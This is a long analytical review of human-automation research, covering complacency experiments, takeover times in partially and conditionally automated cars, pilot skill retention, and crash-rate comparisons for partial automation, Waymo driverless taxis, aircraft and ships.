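Mica Endsley, known for her research on situation awareness, argued in 2024 that the study was too weak to cast doubt on the effect. Skraaning and Jamieson replied in the rejoinder in which they also defended their taxonomy of automation failure.

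| Endsley's objection | The reply |
|---|---|
| Eight crews give only eight measurements for each degree of automation | A larger analysis, with two more scenarios, still found no effect on speed or performance |
| After the first stuck valve, crews would expect another | The solution was not obvious, and crews still differed in whether and when they found it |
| The order of the conditions may have hidden an effect | Each crew met the conditions in a random order |
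| The questionnaire on situation awareness was unvalidated and came after the scenario, when crews knew what had happened | No measure is fully validated for this work, and experienced operators keep updating their knowledge as they go |
| The margins of error for situation awareness overlapped | Such overlap is not informative when the same crews work under every condition |
| Crews had no competing tasks | They had to deal with several developing problems at once |

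The replies about overlapping margins and competing tasks are convincing, but the reply about surprise is not, because it shows that the fault remained hard to fix, not that it remained unexpected. Crews who had already met one stuck valve had a reason to watch for the next, and expecting automation to work is central to explaining why people miss its failures. Random ordering prevents systematic bias, but with eight crews the conditions may still be unevenly matched.

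The larger analysis strengthens the case that any effect on these crews was small. It had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers assumed, though it could still have missed a smaller one. Shayne Loft, another researcher in the debate, recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect, rather than just fail to find one.

Other realistic studies are inconclusive. In one, 20 experienced air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better with a reliable automated aid than with none. With an unreliable aid, they tended to do worse than with none, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Skraaning and Jamieson count this study as evidence against the lumberjack effect because the loss was not statistically significant, while Endsley counts it as evidence for the effect because the trend was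 in the predicted direction.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what the hypothesis claims. Skraaning and Jamieson take it as a universal prediction, so a well-run study that finds no effect counts against it. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes failures of awareness more likely, though clear displays, good training or the type of task may prevent them. Her version is more plausible but harder to disprove, because a critic can attribute any negative result to some favourable condition. Testing it would require specifying in advance which conditions remove the effect.

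Endsley also cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classifies 58% of them as problems of awareness or of being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced crews can lose track of what automation is doing. Like other accident records, they cannot show whether crews with more automation lose track more often.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use professional crews in a realistic simulator and assign each crew to one degree of automation. After a long period of normal work with competing tasks, the automation would fail once, without any alert. Experimenters would measure performance before and after the failure and record where crew members looked. They would also state beforehand how large a drop in performance would matter in practice.

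If 30% of crews missed the failure with less automation and 50% missed it with more, such a test would need about 90 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is much easier to recruit eight crews and test each one under every condition, but each crew can be surprised only once. Airlines and power companies already train crews regularly in simulators. They could collect the data over several years by adding the same unannounced failure to sessions at many sites.

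### Newer automation

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to newer automation, using a simulated task in which people help drones avoid collisions. An aid's error bias is its tendency to make one kind of error more than another. An aid that misses dangers gives people a reason to keep watching when it is silent, while one that raises false alarms gives them a reason to ignore its warnings, even if the two aids are equally reliable overall.

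In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience, which matches the older finding about wrong advice. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice, whereas among the pilots, experience seemed to increase omission errors. The two results are compatible because recognising bad advice takes knowledge, while noticing an unannounced event depends more on continuing to look.

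The mammogram experiment supports the finding on commission errors, but it did not test whether people notice when a learned system fails silently. Radiologists examine each image as part of their job, whereas the driver of a self-steering car may go an hour without having to act.

### From staged failures to rare ones

The experiments support the claim that automated aids cause people to miss events, which accident reports cannot do. Skitka's two groups faced the same events, and the group with the aid missed far more of the events that the aid did not announce. Professional pilots also made errors, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to students. But the 41% figure comes from a task in which the aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. By comparison, the software fault on Qantas 72 had appeared once in more than 28 million flight hours.

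Frequent failures in an experiment probably make participants more watchful than they would be at work. Loft notes that people are often poor at detecting the first failure and better at detecting later ones. An average over many failures may therefore understate how often people miss the first, which is the only one an officer faces if the autopilot fails once in a career. Few experiments have given each participant a single failure, partly because a participant who meets six failures provides six measurements in one session.

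Other features of laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem. Experimenters usually make automation fail at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Loft observed that operators in aviation and defence learn when it is likely to fail, and can watch it more closely at those times. For example, a ship's officer may know that the autopilot steers poorly in a following sea. Such knowledge helps less when a fault is new or a software update has changed how the automation behaves.

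Complacency appeared within 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment, but an hour-long laboratory session is too short to show how a year without automation failures affects an officer's habits, or whether his attention recovers after a near miss. Researchers also cannot safely assume that the miss rate levels off as failures become rarer, because they have seldom tested people at failure rates as low as those of working ships, aircraft and cars.

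## Experiments on taking back control

An operator who notices that the automation has failed still has to regain control before the vehicle reaches the danger. Most experiments on takeovers have used cars, partly because car makers want to let drivers read or watch films on the motorway until they have to take over. Under this arrangement, called conditional automation (SAE Level 3), the car issues a takeover request when it approaches a situation outside its limits. The time budget is the time between the request and when the automation reaches its limit.

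### A takeover at 120 kilometres per hour

A driver who takes over has to notice the request or the hazard, look at the road, understand the situation, decide what to do, move his hands and feet to the controls, and stabilise the car. Suppose he is reading when his car, travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, requests a takeover because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane 233 metres ahead. His time budget, which is the time until the car would reach the lorry at that speed, is seven seconds.

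| Step | Time (seconds) | Distance in this step (metres) | Total distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0.4 | 13 | 13 |
| Look at the road | 0.5 | 17 | 30 |
| Understand the situation | 0.7 | 23 | 53 |
| Decide to brake | 0.4 | 13 | 67 |
| Move a foot to the brake | 0.7 | 23 | 90 |
| Stabilise the car by braking to a stop | 4.2 | 69 | 159 |

The first five steps take 2.7 seconds in total, about the average in published experiments, but the time given for each is illustrative. The last step assumes hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, on a dry road.

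This driver stops with 74 metres to spare. If he took six seconds to reach the brake, he would hit the lorry at about 87 kilometres per hour. With a time budget of seven seconds, he can avoid the lorry by braking alone only if he starts within 4.9 seconds.

In practice the steps overlap, and a driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because this movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

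That measure leaves out the last step, steadying the car, which can take the longest. Schwarz cites data suggesting that, after highly automated driving, a driver may need about 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 to steady the car fully. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds.

### How long drivers take

Many takeovers are not emergencies. A car may hand back control because its motorway exit is approaching. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. They drove at 70 mph and received requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

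The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The car travelled about 60 metres during the quickest response and about 800 metres during the slowest. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The slow responses are striking because the drivers never had to wait long for the next request. But they had no need to hurry, so the 25.7 seconds does not show how fast the slowest driver could have responded in an emergency.

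In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study to find out what lengthens a takeover.

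| Condition | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only* | −1.41 |

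*Five or fewer studies.

In the lorry example, the driver would travel another 44 metres if he were holding a phone, which would cut his margin from 74 metres to about 30. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the request. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, possibly because older drivers compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

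Drivers also take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. In the studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond from their motivation to respond quickly. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over.

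Average takeover times hide the drivers most likely to crash. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and conditions with a higher average also tend to have a wider spread. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so the averages exclude them. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to choose a safe time budget.

### Fast responses and good manoeuvres

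A short takeover time can be a sign of danger. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered violently. In the lorry example, a driver who swerves after one second without checking the next lane would have a very short takeover time but might hit another car.

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that takeovers get better and then worse as the time budget grows. Drivers overreact when they have too little time, and may ignore the request as a false alarm when they have too much. The studies recommended budgets of five to 15 seconds, depending on the scenario and the researchers' priorities. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, which left six seconds of the recommended budget. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin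 to it.

The evidence that a time budget can be too long is less clear, because studies judge takeovers by different standards. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but a driver can achieve that by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. Speed also matters, as one study found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour but too long at 80.

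Some real cars give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations that their lane keeping could not handle. One car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Few drivers could respond in that time, so in practice the driver has to notice the problem before the warning.

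### Drivers who watched the hazard and hit it

Such a driver needs to be watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether watching is enough. Each of 106 Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed another car around a test track at about 70 kilometres per hour, with instructions to supervise it throughout. After 30 minutes of almost faultless automation, the car in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. The driver could also have seen the object from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it.

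The car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. They received no reminders to pay attention, and at some point more than a third of them looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds. One was asleep when the object appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. Reminders kept their eyes on the road much better, yet 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Sixteen of these 21 had taken a half-hour course explaining that the car could not detect objects in the road. Reminding drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 who received this reminder crashed, compared with seven of 30 who took the same course but were reminded only to watch the road. The difference could easily be due to chance.

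The drivers' explanations suggest that many expected the car to act. Those who crashed rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had done. But 11 of the 16 who had taken the course and crashed said they realised too late that they needed to intervene.

A short wait was enough to cause a crash. At 70 kilometres per hour, a car covers 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 1.8 seconds after the object reappears. A driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake can no longer stop in time, but may still be able to steer around the object.

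Drivers therefore need to watch the road, but watching it is not enough. Among the drivers in this experiment who had taken the course, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. But a driver can see a hazard without realising that the automation will not respond to it. In the earlier model of supervision, this error counts towards *m*, the share of automation failures that the operator misses. A driver monitoring system that tracks the eyes cannot detect it, because the system measures where the driver is looking, not what he expects the car to do.

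Experiencing one failure did not reliably correct that expectation. For 16 of the drivers, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

The 28% figure is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road, because the track had no other traffic, a backup driver was in the car, and the objects were soft. Some participants said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Even so, most of the explanations concerned trust in the car, and drivers had built that trust through experience that resembled ordinary use of a reliable system.

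Drivers may also respond late to hazards they recognise. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision when using hands-free partial automation than when driving manually. Most drivers responded to hazards proactively during manual driving.

### What pilots lose and what they keep

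Bainbridge argued that automation erodes both manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Casner and colleagues tested the two separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble reasoning about the flight, including keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

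These pilots could still make the movements a takeover requires, but were weaker at understanding and deciding. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at the reasoning tasks. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people keep knowledge by using it. However, the experiment did not follow pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost or whether mind-wandering caused the loss. With only 16 pilots, it also provides little evidence about the least practised pilots.

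People who can perform a skill in a planned test may still fail to perform it in an emergency. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) compared how 20 airline pilots recovered from a simulated stall when they expected it and when they did not. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they were all qualified and knew the procedure. The crew of Air France 447 had to deal with other problems as well as an unexpected stall.

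A test in which pilots know what is coming therefore overstates how well they would cope without warning. In the driving studies, drivers similarly responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the takeover request.

### Few experiments with ships

Few comparable experiments deal with ships. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) reviewed 74 studies of how people work with automated transport and found 41 about roads, 21 about aviation and only nine about ships. In one of the nine, Pazouki and colleagues tested how quickly trainee deck officers in a ship simulator recognised that the autopilot had failed. They found no correlation between recognition time and trust in automation, and the quickest trainee trusted it most. The experiment has little bearing on how well an officer handles the ship after recognising a failure.

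The steps of a takeover should be the same on a ship as in a car, but the times would differ. At 16 knots, a ship covers about half a kilometre in a minute. Its officer may have several minutes to understand the situation, but a heavy ship turns slowly, so stabilising it takes much longer than stabilising a car. Simply scaling up the driving results would not account for these differences.

Remote operation adds to the uncertainty. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, and identifies handovers and emergencies as the points where operators' unsafe actions are concentrated. Some operators on shore monitor the ship and decide for themselves when to intervene, while others stand by until the system asks for help. An operator on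 standby is much like a driver who is reading when the takeover request comes, except that the operator cannot look out of a window to see what is happening. More experiments are needed to establish how much time an operator on standby would need to take control.

### Simulators, test tracks and warned participants

Simulators let researchers expose many people to the same hazard without risking their lives. They are good for comparing conditions, such as holding a phone and having it in a holder. The takeover times they measure are less certain to match those on the road, because a driver who cannot get hurt may feel less urgency. Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used real cars.

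*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers in a Tesla Model S on public roads. The distributions of takeover times were strongly correlated, which supports using simulators to study routine takeovers. But the correlation does not mean the times were equal, and routine takeovers do not show how people would respond to an emergency.

Liang and colleagues contrast the simulator average with the 1.14-second average for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The comparison is a poor test of whether simulators are accurate, because manufacturers' test drivers are trained and are supposed to stay alert. Ordinary drivers may need practice. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues concluded from an on-road study that people need repeated takeovers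 before they can resume control easily.

On a test track, the car, its movement and the obstacle are real, but participants still know they are in an experiment. Most sessions are also short. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) calculated in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that participants in the meta-analysed experiments drove for an average of 51 minutes, often with several takeovers. This gives them little opportunity to become drowsy or to forget that a takeover is likely.

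De Winter and colleagues also question the usual scenario. To give seven seconds' notice of an obstacle at 120 kilometres per hour, a car has to detect it reliably from 233 metres away. If it can do that, they argue, it should be able to brake by itself. Their objection applies less to roadworks and motorway exits, but a car can anticipate those from a map and could give 20 seconds' notice or more. When an obstacle is unexpected, the car may never request a takeover. They cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of self-driving test cars, in which the human driver initiated about three-quarters. Yet only 34 of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis came from takeovers without a request.

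## Crash records, fleet data and surveys

Researchers need crash reports, insurance claims and mileage records to measure how often people crash with and without automation in ordinary use, because experiments cannot show this. The best-known claim from such records is that human error causes about 94% of crashes.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

Between 2005 and 2007, American investigators went to the scenes of 6,949 crashes. According to *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008), each crash involved at least one light passenger vehicle too damaged to drive away, and 5,470 of the crashes form a nationally representative sample. For each crash, the investigator normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. The following shares of all crashes are based on national estimates in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes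 Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015).

| Critical reason | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver did not recognise the danger (inattention, distraction, poor lookout) | 39% |
| Driver made a bad decision (too fast, illegal manoeuvre, misjudged gap) | 31% |
| Driver controlled the vehicle badly | 10% |
| Driver was asleep or otherwise not performing | 7% |
| Other driver error | 7% |
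| Vehicle | 2% |
| Road or weather | 2% |
| Unknown | 2% |

The first five rows add up to 94%. But NHTSA warned that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain of events, and that it is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. If a driver with worn tyres brakes too late on a wet road, at a junction where a tree hides the stop sign, the investigator has to pick one reason and may well pick the late braking. Drivers in those years did nearly all the steering and braking themselves, so the last failure was usually theirs. Investigators also inspected mainly the outside of the vehicles, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

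People have ignored the warning. A resident of Maine told the state legislature that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and used this to argue against vehicle safety inspections. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports a campaign by the Vision Zero Network, a road safety group, to stop public agencies from using the figure. The group's director said the myth keeps communities from adopting effective policies and road designs.

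The survey also doesn't show that automation could prevent 94% of crashes. An automated system that doesn't get distracted or fall asleep might avoid most of the crashes in the first and fourth rows, which together make up about 45% of the total. Many bad decisions involve speeding or breaking other rules, and automation prevents those only if its designers make it obey the rules. Automation also causes new crashes, and the survey has no information about these. If automation prevented 60 of every 100 crashes and caused 15 new ones, the total would fall by 45%. Some of the new crashes might count as driver error, because the last failure in the chain would be the driver's failure to step in.

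### Crash rates with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has tried to measure the effect of partial automation directly. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and MINI cars from 2013 to 2017. She used police crash reports from 17 states and odometer readings to compare cars that had partial automation with cars that had only crash avoidance systems, which brake or steer briefly in an emergency. She counted motorway crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, both of which partial automation ought to prevent.

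She then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and these systems could steer at such speeds only when following another vehicle. If the automation was preventing crashes, it should have reduced them on motorways but had little effect on slow roads. In the table, 1.00 means no difference between the two groups of cars, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

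| Crashes per mile, relative to cars with crash avoidance only | Motorways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation had about a quarter fewer crashes on motorways. Their advantage on slow roads was at least as large, so something other than the automation probably explains much of the difference. Cicchino suggests better headlights, since the gap in lane departures was wider in the dark, or the driving habits of people who paid extra for the system.

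Her data showed which cars had the system but not when drivers switched it on. In a trial of Volvo's equivalent system, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used theirs for 20%, even a perfect system could have prevented only about 20% of their motorway crashes, less than the 26% reduction in the table. This is another reason to doubt that the automation was responsible for the reduction.

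Low use can also hide a real effect. A system that halved the risk whenever it was on, but was on for only 20% of the miles, would reduce crashes by 10%, too little for a study of this size to detect. If the system instead raised the risk by half, the 10% increase in crashes would be just as hard to detect. Among owners of GM cars with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, 28% never used it. Nearly half of the rest used it for less than a tenth of the distance they drove on roads where it was available.

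Other studies that Cicchino reviews also found no clear benefit from partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's data affiliate, examined insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models. Cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but adding partial automation did not reduce claims further. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise.

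The possible benefit is limited, because only 6% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021 happened on interstates and were of kinds the system could prevent. A perfect system that drivers used half the time would prevent at most 3% of recorded crashes, and crash avoidance systems already prevent some of those.

IIHS (2024) quotes its president, David Harkey, as comparing partial automation to power windows and heated seats. The comparison is fair to partial automation's proven safety benefits, but it leaves out a possible harm. Unlike heated seats, partial automation may give drivers a reason to stop watching the road.

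### Glances and phones on real roads

In a naturalistic study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to cars and record people's ordinary driving. Cicchino cites several road studies, some of them naturalistic, in which drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer when partial automation was on. They also did other things at the wheel more often. Yet in a naturalistic study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

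These findings are compatible, because automation may keep a steadier distance in normal traffic while leaving the driver less prepared for a stopped car, the trade-off the lumberjack effect predicts. But drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they waited for a quiet stretch of road, they would brake less and look at their phones more even if the automation had no effect. Comparing similar traffic conditions reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a driver might also switch the system on to use a phone.

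Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told a hearing in March 2026 that hands-free systems are conveniences. According to a report carried by the radio station WDBO, she said they do not improve safety, because people who use them often pay less attention. Her explanation is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. Researchers have found more inattention and no clear reduction in crashes, but they have not shown that the inattention cancels out a safety benefit.

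### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

The best independent comparison of driverless taxis with human drivers is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It could include only Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, not counting motorways.

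Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report even minor bumps, which human drivers rarely report to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They kept the doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's crash rate. This left Waymo with 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

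| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
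| Any type, with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The overall reduction of 68% is well established, but the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists are too wide to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate. At the human rate, about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none.

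Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It follows the method of a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo counts about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with 58 expected from its human benchmark. If the benchmark is correct, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, allowing for chance variation in a small count. The larger mileage also provides more evidence on pedestrians and cyclists, about whom Teoh and colleagues could not reach a conclusion. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 on the benchmark, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

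Waymo's cars showed the smallest improvement in rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169. The IIHS data suggest this is because most of Waymo's rear-end crashes happen when another vehicle hits its car from behind, which better automation in the car ahead can only partly prevent.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city streets have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also corrects for underreporting, since NHTSA estimates that 32% are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

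The choice of area and weighting can greatly change the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate of only 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and does not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars use but depends on more modelling. The Waymo cars' rate of 0.67 is about half the lower human figure. The size of the benefit in San Francisco is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to find a reasonable benchmark that would eliminate it.

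Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating how road safety changes when Waymo replaces average driving, but it does not show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a separate study of insurance claims, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Modern safety equipment in human-driven cars therefore made little difference to the result.

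### Failures that crash rates leave out

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the event does not appear in any crash rate.

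In this case, the automation stopped and the person meant to help it made the error. Waymo's software had also failed in a similar way on its own. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still on and its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record, an online case registry, states that most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after Waymo had installed the update.

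A fleet that runs the same software can also fail all at once. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that groups of Waymo cars stood still at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, whereas one gap in Waymo's software can affect every car that meets the same conditions. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars because the software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA lists loss of control as the danger. A low average crash rate in dry weather would give little warning of such a fault.

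In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from between cars near a school. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that she had minor injuries. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause.

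### Why one safety figure cannot cover both systems

People call both partially automated and driverless cars "self-driving", but the two kinds of crash rate measure different things. In the earlier model of supervision, a driverless car's crash rate depends only on *p*, while a partially automated car's also depends on the driver's missed failures and wrong overrides. Waymo's driverless record therefore doesn't show how often a Ford or Nissan driver would miss a failure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that monotony and excessive trust are risks of supervision.

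Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, which the Waymo studies leave out. The studies also count miles differently. Cicchino had to count every mile an equipped car drove, with the system on or off, while Waymo counts only driverless miles. An average of their results would change whenever one kind of car drove a larger share of the miles, even if neither kind became safer or more dangerous.

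### Aircraft and ships

Airlines have used automation for much longer. Airbus's accident statistics divide passenger jets into four generations, the latest of which has envelope protection, flight control software that stops pilots' commands from taking the aircraft beyond set limits. Each generation has had a lower rate of fatal accidents per flight than the one before. This is good evidence that highly automated airliners are safer overall. But newer jets also have more reliable engines and better terrain warnings, so the rates don't show how much of the improvement comes from automation.

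The share of accidents caused by human error can rise without pilots getting worse, because equipment failures may have become less common. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a 1988 estimate that human causes account for 80% of aviation accidents, a share that had grown as automation spread. If human error caused 50 accidents in one period and 20 in the next, while accidents from broken equipment fell from 50 to 5, the human share would rise from 50% to 80% even though accidents from human error had fallen by more than half.

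In 2013 a working group on flight deck automation reported to the FAA that pilots frequently deal with equipment faults and other risks before these cause harm, and that aviation relies on them to do so. It also reported that some pilots depend too much on automation and that mode errors persist. The first finding is an important correction to accident files, which omit the cases in which pilots prevented an accident, but it doesn't provide a success rate. To calculate one, researchers would also need to know how many missed faults did not lead to accidents.

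Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of the incidents pilots voluntarily reported to NASA involved overreliance on automation. They also cite a study of 143 incidents from the same reporting system, in which overreliance accounted for 2.77% of errors of situation awareness. The two percentages must describe different sets of reports, and neither shows how many incidents occur per flight.

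Data on shipping are even more limited. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) received reports of accidents involving 1,753 vessels in 2024, according to Nautilus' *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025). Turning such counts into useful rates would require records of how many hours ships spend under autopilot, in how much traffic and with how many people on the bridge. Ships sail under many flags and through many countries' waters, so no single authority has all of this information.

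In its annual report of July 2025, MAIB called for a radical rethink of the role of human watchkeepers, saying that "humans do not make good monitors" and are often reluctant to use alerts that would warn them of trouble. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) adds that MAIB saw no sign of serious collisions between merchant ships becoming less common. These are experienced investigators' judgments, and they agree with the laboratory evidence on monitoring. But without traffic figures, a steady number of collisions doesn't show whether the risk per voyage has changed.

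### What operators say

Unlike crash records, surveys can show what operators believe. Cicchino cites several studies in which members of the public, and sometimes owners, overestimated what partial automation can do. The Volvo test-track experiment suggests that such beliefs can contribute to crashes, but a survey cannot show how often they do so on the road.

Asking people how often they practice a skill is also a poor substitute for testing it. In the Boeing 747 simulator study, the pilots' reasoning was weaker than their hand-flying, so a survey that asked only how often they flew by hand would have missed the weaker skill.

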